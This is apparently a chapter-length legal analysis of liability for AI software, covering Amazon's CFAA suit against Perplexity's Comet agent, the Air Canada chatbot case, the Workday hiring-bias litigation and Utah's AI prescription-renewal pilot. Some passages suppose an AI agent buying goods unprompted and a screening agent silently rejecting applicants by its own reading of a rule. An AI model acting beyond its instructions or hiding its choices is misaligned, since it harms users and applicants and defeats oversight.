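Comet consists of a browser and an AI feature that run on the user's computer, and AI systems that run on Perplexity's servers. The Ninth Circuit called the AI feature the Assistant. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in support of Perplexity, describes how these parts fit together much as the court does.

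Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a kettle. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers along with the user's request. The AI systems there work out the next step, such as clicking on a particular kettle, and send back an instruction. The Assistant clicks inside the browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. This repeats until the order is complete.

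Only the browser contacts Amazon, and it handles the login. According to the EFF brief, Comet stores the customer's password only on the customer's computer and never sends it to Perplexity's servers. After a login, Amazon gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the customer on later visits. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's computer, with the customer's cookie, whether the customer or the Assistant clicked.

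Amazon described the same system differently in a December 2025 filing, summarised in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). Amazon argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the traffic, even if it passes through a user's computer. Perplexity's servers choose each click, but the user's computer sends each request. The courts had to decide which of those facts matters under a law that punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer.

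### "Access" before AI agents

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 with computer break-ins in mind. One of the lawmakers' examples was a gang of teenagers who got into the computer system of a New York cancer centre and could have changed patients' radiation doses. The Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and obtains information from it. A violation can be a crime, and a victim who has lost at least $5,000 can sue. Amazon's letter lists the cost of tracking and blocking Comet among its losses.

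Amazon's most helpful precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that showed people's updates from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it also used their Facebook data to send promotional messages. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA despite the users' consent. It compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box but is banned from the bank for bringing a shotgun. That person needs the bank's permission as well as the friend's.

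Later decisions narrowed the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department's policy forbade using it for that purpose. The Court read "access" in its technical sense, as entering a computer system or part of one, and asked whether the person could enter, which it described as whether the gates were up or down.

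The Ninth Circuit applied this test in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), where a company had copied public LinkedIn profiles. Anyone with a browser could see those pages, so there was no gate, and copying them was not access "without authorization". The same year, in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a federal trial court in California considered a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The court declined to extend CFAA liability to the extension because it was not communicating with Facebook's servers.

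### What the two courts decided

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until the court decides the whole case. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026. She found the question close but thought Amazon would probably win. She relied on *Power Ventures* because Amazon too had sent a letter withdrawing any permission. According to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*, she reasoned that the permission users gave Comet to enter their accounts was not necessarily permission from Amazon to use its computers.

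The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Perplexity had asked for Amazon to post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Chesney refused because she had too little information to estimate those losses. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order just before it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so the order never kept Comet off Amazon.

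At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. This analogy is close to the safe deposit box, and he said much of the case depended on finding the proper one. His colleague John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a wire report carried by Stockopedia.

In its decision of 4 August, written by Judge Milan Smith, the court rejected the idea that Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. It found that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, since only the browser does. It also found that Perplexity does not use the Assistant as a tool to gain access, because the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant could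 not be the one that entered either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation such as a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The court also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judges read that decision as mainly about authorisation, and thought the earlier court had assumed without much analysis that Power itself had accessed Facebook. They found *BrandTotal* closer, although the Assistant does much more than the extension in that case did.

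Any remaining doubt favoured Perplexity because of the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The same CFAA wording governs prosecutions and private lawsuits, so the rule applies in both. The judges were concerned that, on Amazon's reading, customers could face criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. They also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

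The two courts did not really answer the same question. Chesney asked whose permission counts, on the footing that Perplexity was the one entering. The Ninth Circuit asked who was entering, and once it had settled on the user, it did not need to decide whether a user's permission can override a website's refusal. *Power Ventures* therefore still stands in the way of a company that does enter. (Some scholars would go further than either court and let users delegate any access they have.)

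Someone who breaks in with a tool has still broken in, so it matters whose tool the Assistant is. The court treated it as the user's tool because the user chose the task and the user's computer sent the requests. That is a reasonable reading of a law about entering computers, but it gives software an advantage over a human assistant. If the user gave a password to a personal shopper whom Amazon had banned, the shopper would be a person accessing Amazon's computers and could well be liable under *Power Ventures*. When the Assistant does the same job in the user's browser, only the user has accessed those computers under the court's reading.

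The decision is less convincing on the California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which defines access more broadly to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged this but held that this claim also failed, because the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access. Perplexity's servers determine the clicks, and the clicks cause input to Amazon's computers, so there is a fair argument that Perplexity caused the access.

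The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the facts before them. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their disclaimer: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges did not address whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users".

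### Back in the trial court

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had not deferred to the trial judge's findings of fact or followed an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (summarised in MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from servers contradicts. If the disputed statement is about how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could matter a great deal, because the ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's directly. A court that found they did would not be bound to reach the same result. The new complaint also relies more on contract law than on hacking law, as the Ninth Circuit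 invited in a footnote.

Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use login details held in secure storage without reading them. Amazon did not need a court order to block Muse. The Ninth Circuit's decision limits whom Amazon can sue under the CFAA, but it does not require Amazon to let any agent in.

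### Changing the facts

The result could change if Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and the user typed requests into an app. The user would notice little difference, but Perplexity's computers would contact Amazon's directly, and the main reason for the Ninth Circuit's decision would be gone. Perplexity would probably be safe on product pages that anyone can see, because of *hiQ*. Inside customers' accounts, the case would be much closer to *Power Ventures*, and Amazon's letter would count heavily against Perplexity. Amazon would have had an even stronger case against Buy with Pro, since Perplexity managed the accounts as well. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use.

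Perplexity could still argue that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, even when the browser runs in Perplexity's data centre. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, cites *Cablevision*, a case about a company that recorded television programmes for customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, but the same reasoning might apply to a user who presses "buy".

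There is some reason for liability under a criminal law to depend on where a provider runs its software, odd as that seems. With Comet, Perplexity's servers never receive the user's password, while a provider that runs the browser on its own servers would normally have to hold the means of getting into the account, which is a greater risk to the customer.

Suppose Comet runs on the user's computer as before, but the Assistant orders the user a new kettle from Amazon without being told to. The Ninth Circuit stressed that the Assistant "relies on direction from the user" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026), but here the user gave none. The CFAA requires intentional access, and the user did not intend any. The Assistant cannot violate the Act because it is not a person. That leaves Perplexity, whose servers selected Amazon but never contacted it.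 A court could stretch "access" to include Perplexity, or conclude that nobody violated the Act. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does, and thinks that at some "undefined and currently invisible line" the provider will become responsible.

In a more common, intermediate case, the user asks for a kettle without naming a shop, and the Assistant picks Amazon. The user intended to buy a kettle but perhaps not to access Amazon. Contract law can deal with this more easily, because attribution under UNCITRAL's Model Law does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The user could therefore be the buyer without having intentionally accessed Amazon.

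Finally, suppose Amazon sues the user for breach of its terms. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning helps Amazon in this case, because if the user enters the site using the Assistant as a tool, then the user has brought a forbidden tool. Amazon would need to prove only that the user agreed to the terms and broke them, not that there was any hacking. But the damages for one kettle would be tiny, and suing customers is bad for business, so Amazon is more likely to close accounts or, as with Muse, block the agent.

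It is less clear whether users could also be liable under the CFAA. In *Van Buren*'s terms, the gate is open to a customer with a valid login, but the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. The rule of lenity would favour the customer, and the Ninth Circuit plainly did not want to make criminals of people who use an AI browser.

Providers can also still face claims other than hacking. After hiQ won its CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit, the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ consented to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. If a provider has not agreed to a website's terms, the website might instead sue it for interfering with the website's contracts with customers, or for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case computers.

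Goldman compares Perplexity to RMG, the defendant in a 2007 ticket-resale case. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG supplied software that brokers used to quickly buy scarce tickets from Ticketmaster. It also kept helping the brokers, for instance by relaying their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG so that Ticketmaster was less likely to block them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now leave Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether the older case suggests that Amazon should beat Perplexity on other grounds.

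The comparison helps Amazon in one respect, because Perplexity, like RMG, stayed involved after supplying its software. By Amazon's account, it updated Comet within a day to defeat a block, and its servers guide every purchase. But if RMG relayed the requests through its own machines, it had the kind of direct contact with Ticketmaster that the Ninth Circuit found missing in Comet. The harm also differs, since RMG's customers got tickets ahead of ordinary fans, while Comet's users are ordinary customers buying things Amazon wants to sell them.

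### Who should decide which agents may enter

Amazon's spokesperson compared AI agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon also told the Ninth Circuit that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents. This argument has some merit, because if a hijacked agent makes unwanted purchases, Amazon has to deal with the returns and the angry customer, even though it did not choose the agent and may not know that one was involved. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

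The delivery comparison fits Comet only loosely, because a delivery app sells a restaurant's meals to the app's own customers, while Comet's user already has an account with Amazon. But this difference does not help Perplexity much, because a physical shop can generally turn away a customer's personal shopper, and Perplexity's supporters need to explain why a website should be different.

EFF and its allies, including Firefox maker Mozilla, focus on what would happen if a website could use a hacking law to enforce its preferences. They argue that a site could then forbid password managers, or the screen readers that blind people depend on. Companies have already used the CFAA against comparison shopping tools, and in 2020 Facebook threatened the makers of an alternative browser under anti-hacking laws. The brief also cites research that depends on automated browsing, such as a study that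 found Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union add that journalists and researchers often study platforms with tools that volunteers allow into their own accounts, much as Comet's users do.

These are strong arguments against turning a broken website rule into a federal crime. They are weaker against Amazon's other options, such as blocking an agent or closing an account, which don't send anyone to prison. Goldman worries that if websites can exclude people by contract too easily, ordinary users will break rules they have never read, but also thinks website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors. Amazon had made its wishes clear.

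Requiring agents to identify themselves would let Amazon watch for hijacked agents without banning all of them. But Amazon's terms would still bar agents that do so from customers' accounts, and identifying themselves would make them easier to block. A provider that competes with Amazon therefore has little reason to disclose its agent unless it also gets some right of access, which the AI AGENT Act would create.

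## Companies that answer and hire through software: Air Canada and Workday

Comet's users chose their own shopping assistant, but a passenger who asks an airline's chatbot a question, or an applicant whose CV goes through a screening program, deals with software that somebody else chose. If that software makes a mistake, they can try to hold responsible either the organisation that used it or the company that made it. In Canada, Jake Moffatt brought a claim against Air Canada over a wrong answer from its chatbot. In California, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which made the software that employers had used on his job applications, but did not sue the employers.

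### A wrong answer about a refund

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada would not consider requests made after the trip.

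Moffatt bought a ticket for $794.98 and, a few days later, a return ticket for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for it on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

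Moffatt claimed $880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

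Air Canada never explained its argument, so the idea of the chatbot as a separate entity is Rivers's reading of it. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given the answer, since a company is normally liable for careless statements by its help-desk staff. Rivers therefore did not need a theory of what a chatbot is, or the doctrine of apparent authority, which the legal scholars DeMott and Mik have discussed in connection with chatbots.

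He treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not used the term. He found that Moffatt had proved the five things such a claim requires. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's answer was misleading, since the airline's actual rule was the reverse. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because customers have no reason to trust one part of a website over another or to check one part against another. Relying on it had cost Moffatt money, because Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare.

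Of the five findings, carelessness has the least support. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers more or less inferred the carelessness from the wrong answer. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that a rare mistake is not negligence. The customer might then lose, even though the chatbot's statements would still be the company's own.

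Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges, which he put at $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (He seems to have made two mistakes of $10 each in adding up. The tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not $1,630.36, and the bereavement fares come to $969.48, not $979.48, so Moffatt should have received another $20.)

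### How far the ruling reaches

Lawyers around the world have discussed this decision, but it does not bind any court. An employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions without an oral hearing. Five days after the decision, Steve Hedley, a legal academic at University College Cork, sent a note to a mailing list of private-law scholars calling it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on Barry Sookman's website, describes the decision as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

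Rivers also left open how far a company's terms and conditions can protect it. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but did not submit them as evidence, so he rejected that defence. An airline that submitted a clear disclaimer might do better.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a state court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned that the chatbot could be wrong and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The ruling is compatible with Rivers's decision against Air Canada, because Moffatt did believe the chatbot, which was answering a question about its own airline's rules, and Rivers's decision mentions no warning.

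Connecticut has adopted a similar rule for employers. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a state law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there could not make Air Canada's argument about its own screening software. Mobley's case is about whether the company that made the software is also liable.

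### Suing the maker of the software

Workday sells personnel software to thousands of organisations. Applicants typically come across it on the employer's website, where it collects and screens their applications. Mobley is an African American man over 40 with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the one he was already doing there as a contractor.

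Mobley sued in February 2023 under three federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination at work. These laws mainly apply to employers, and none of those jobs were at Workday. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because the facts it alleged did not put Workday in any category the laws cover. He added more detail about what the software did, and in July 2024 she let the central claims proceed.

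All three laws define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Workday argued that those words only make employers liable for what their agents do. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin held that the words also make the agents themselves liable. She followed federal appeals courts in other parts of the country, which treat a company as an employer's agent if the employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing.

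In one of those cases, from 1982, an outside administrator of a retirement plan used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men than for women. The court held the administrator liable as an agent because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it. The court did not ask whether people or machines did the calculations. Lin concluded that it makes no difference whether a company rejects applicants by having a person read their CVs or by running software.

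According to Mobley, Workday's customers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Workday advertised on its website that its software did this automatically, and the rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggested that no human had been involved.

Lin excluded ordinary software. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in determining whom to hire. The same goes for the provider of the email program that the employer uses to send rejections. As Mobley described it, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

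At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for that discrimination. Lin thought Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition of an employer.

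Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because employment agencies find candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had filed a brief describing Workday as both an agent and an employment agency, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged no facts to show that Workday meant to exclude anyone.

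The remaining claims were of disparate impact, which means that a practice excludes a disproportionate share of a protected group, whether or not anyone intends it. These claims work well in cases about software because a court does not have to find a state of mind, the issue on which the judges in *Quoine* disagreed.

The "agent" in this ruling differs from an agent under the Restatement, who works under the principal's control. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision had spared individual supervisors from liability, partly because employers control them closely and will correct them if the employer has to pay. Lin reasoned that Workday's customers, as far as the complaint showed, did not have that kind of control over Workday or its software. The lack of close control therefore weighed in favor of Workday's liability. The agent in the ruling is Workday, the company. Lin sometimes wrote of employers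 delegating functions to the tools themselves, but she did not suggest that software could be a defendant.

### The collective action

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim as a collective action, which people join by opting in. At this early stage, a judge mainly looks at whether the allegations are plausible and the applicants' claims are similar enough. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

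Workday replied that nobody fitted this description, since its software did not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin disagreed. One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She held that Workday's AI could take part in a decision even if it could not reject anyone automatically. An applicant with a "low" score could count as someone the software had declined to recommend.

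She settled on a three-part definition. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application. The result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically. She told the two sides to work out which scores amount to a recommendation.

Applicants were excluded if the software had screened them only by criteria that the employer alone had chosen, because in their cases Workday would be no different from the maker of the spreadsheet. Workday could still try to show that its AI merely carried out employers' preferences, but only at a later stage and with evidence.

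Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so the number of possible members is very large. Lin did not think this was a reason to keep applicants from learning about the lawsuit.

### The position in late 2026

Mobley's side has since added claims under California's anti-discrimination law. HR Dive reports that Lin first dismissed some of these claims but let the plaintiffs revise them. In June 2026 she accepted the new version, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under the state law Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the applicants do not have to show first that Workday's customers are liable.

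Other rulings have made the case harder to prove or slower to resolve. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a decision of 1 June that the results of Workday's bias tests are covered by attorney-client privilege, so the company does not have to give them to the applicants. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

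By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. The plaintiffs had also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, which would leave its members to sue one by one. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features in dispute, that each customer turns them on and configures them, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined.

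One of Workday's arguments could seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case if the evidence supports it. In their statements, the plaintiffs describe applying to 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says that employers in both groups either rejected them or did not reply. That would suggest that the AI features did not keep them from being hired. But most applications for most jobs fail, so the comparison means little without rejection rates for older and younger applicants. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained did not include it.

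Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In the 2024 ruling, the court assumed Mobley's allegations were true and decided only that Workday can be liable if they are.

### Swapping the defendants

Rivers treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline, while Lin treated Workday, a software maker, as answerable because employers had handed hiring work over to it. The difference between the two approaches becomes clear when each ruling is applied to the other case.

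The screening software ran on employers' websites, much as the chatbot ran on Air Canada's. On Rivers's reasoning, each employer would be responsible for the rejections that came from its site. Existing discrimination law supports that conclusion. In 1978 the Supreme Court noted that employers cannot avoid their responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programs to "corporate shells", and Lin quoted the passage. But Rivers did not consider whether anyone besides the website's owner might be liable, so his reasoning does not settle whether Workday is.

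Lin's reasoning is harder to apply to whoever built Air Canada's chatbot. Her test interprets the words "any agent" in three statutes about discrimination, and the law of negligent misrepresentation has no such words. The supplier might seem to pass the test, because airlines have traditionally answered passengers' questions themselves, but Moffatt would still have had to show that the supplier owed a duty of care to a passenger it had no dealings with. Courts elsewhere may find the idea of a delegated function attractive, but it is not yet a general principle.

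Still, neither judge let anyone escape liability on the ground that software had done the work, and both rulings can apply to the same rejected job application. The employer could be liable for using the software, and Workday for taking on part of the hiring. Their contract would then largely determine how they split the cost. Both rulings treat software as not itself responsible, but that doesn't settle much. The Ninth Circuit's view that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person" helped Perplexity, while Workday may be liable for what its tools did.

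Holding the software's maker responsible has practical advantages. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers used AI tools in hiring, but notes that there have been few lawsuits, perhaps because applicants often don't know about the tools. An applicant who sued a single employer would have only one rejection as evidence, which proves very little. Mobley could point to more than 100 rejections from companies in different industries that all used Workday's software. Workday can also correct any fault in the software for all its customers at once. However, Workday may be held responsible for results that depend on how each customer set up the software, as it argues in its November filings.

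### Taking part or carrying out

Lin's distinction between taking part in a decision and carrying it out mechanically works well for spreadsheets but is harder to apply to an AI agent that follows instructions in ordinary language. If a hospital gives such an agent 300 applications for nursing jobs and asks for the ten best, the agent plainly takes part in the decision, because the hospital has not defined "best".

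The hospital might instead tell the agent to reject everyone without a nursing licence. Some applicants will have a foreign licence, or one that is up for renewal. With a spreadsheet filter, someone at the hospital would have to decide how to enter those cases, but an AI agent may decide for itself and not mention it. If it rejects every nurse with a foreign licence, it has helped to decide whom to exclude, even though it was applying the hospital's seemingly mechanical rule.

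The same product can therefore carry out the employer's decision on one application and contribute to the decision on another in the same batch. A court could ask whether the employer's instruction had already determined the result. If every competent product would have rejected the same person on the same instruction, the employer made the decision. If competent products would have disagreed, the software contributed to the decision. A nurse with no licence would be in the first group, and a nurse with a foreign licence might well be in the second.

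On this approach, most work that people give to AI agents would count as taking part, because people use an agent largely to avoid spelling out every criterion. The line would then excuse few providers, and more would depend on whether the employer had delegated anything to the provider.

That part of the test is fairly easy to apply to Workday, which sells hiring software. But suppose a manager at the hospital pastes the applications into a general-purpose AI agent whose provider has never offered to screen nurses and does not know that anyone uses it to do so. Lin excluded the spreadsheet's maker because a spreadsheet takes no part in the decision, but this agent does take part. Read literally, her test could make the provider an "employer" under discrimination law whenever a customer used its product to choose staff.

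A court could avoid that result by requiring the provider to have taken on the function, for example by advertising the product for hiring. This would be similar to the Restatement's rule that nobody becomes an agent without agreeing to it. The limit seems sensible, but it would bring back part of the gap that worried Lin. A biased general-purpose model could affect applicants at far more employers than any specialised product, and those applicants would have to sue the employers one at a time.

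Employers may also have a person approve each rejection. Under Willis's test for public authorities, an employer that still uses its own judgment on every application has not delegated the decision. Under Lin's 2025 order, which sets a lower bar, the software still takes part in the decision when a recruiter sees a "low" score and then makes the final choice.

Workday's argument that recruiters decide whom to reject is closer to Willis's test. The company says the court can only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent. If Lin agrees in March, applicants could still try to show that the software took part in rejecting them. But each would need evidence of how a particular recruiter used the software's scores, and few could afford to gather it over a single lost job.

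## Acts reserved to certain people: prescriptions, legal representation and votes

Employers may hand hiring work to a company such as Workday, even if they must answer for the results. Other acts are reserved, meaning the law allows only a certain person or a licensed class of people to do them. Patients cannot renew their own prescriptions, so they cannot authorise an AI agent to do it, because nobody can delegate a power they do not have. American voters have the power to vote, but they may not send anyone else to the polling station to vote for them.

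### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, would renew prescriptions for people in the state. A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

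Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules for 12 months, but it did not license the software as a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although its title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The main waiver covers the ban on practising a licensed profession without a licence, and applies only to renewing prescriptions. Another relaxes the telehealth rules so that the system does not have to keep medical records for its patients. A third protects clinicians who work for Doctronic. A renewal can be issued under the name of a clinician who has had no contact with the patient, so the prescriber is still formally a human, and the division will not discipline that clinician for relying on the AI.

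A state cannot waive federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on the agency not enforcing that law.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements, including antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and vitamin E. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memo says kidney tests are relevant. In May 2026 the office proposed removing flecainide, which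 treats irregular heartbeats, and adding screening questions and compulsory doctor's visits for some blood thinners. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the state's medical board, lists one unnamed drug, probably flecainide, as removed.

The agreement divides the trial into three phases. In the first, a doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone to the pharmacy. In the third, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Later descriptions differ from the agreement. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today, in an article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that the first phase covers 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would mean far more checks. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program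 in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases rather than all of them.

Under Willis's test for public authorities, doctors who apply their own minds to every prescription renewal have not delegated the decision. The first phase therefore tests the AI as an assistant. Delegation starts in the second phase, when a patient may have been taking the pills for days before a doctor reviews the case.

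### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, patients keep any rights they have to sue, and Doctronic must cover claims against the state offices that approved the trial. But the AI policy office found a statement in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", along with a cap on each claim of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The state's slides list changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the trial.

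Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but that helps only if a court would hold the company liable. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

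### Results and objections

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They also thought 31% of the cases the AI had referred did not need a doctor.

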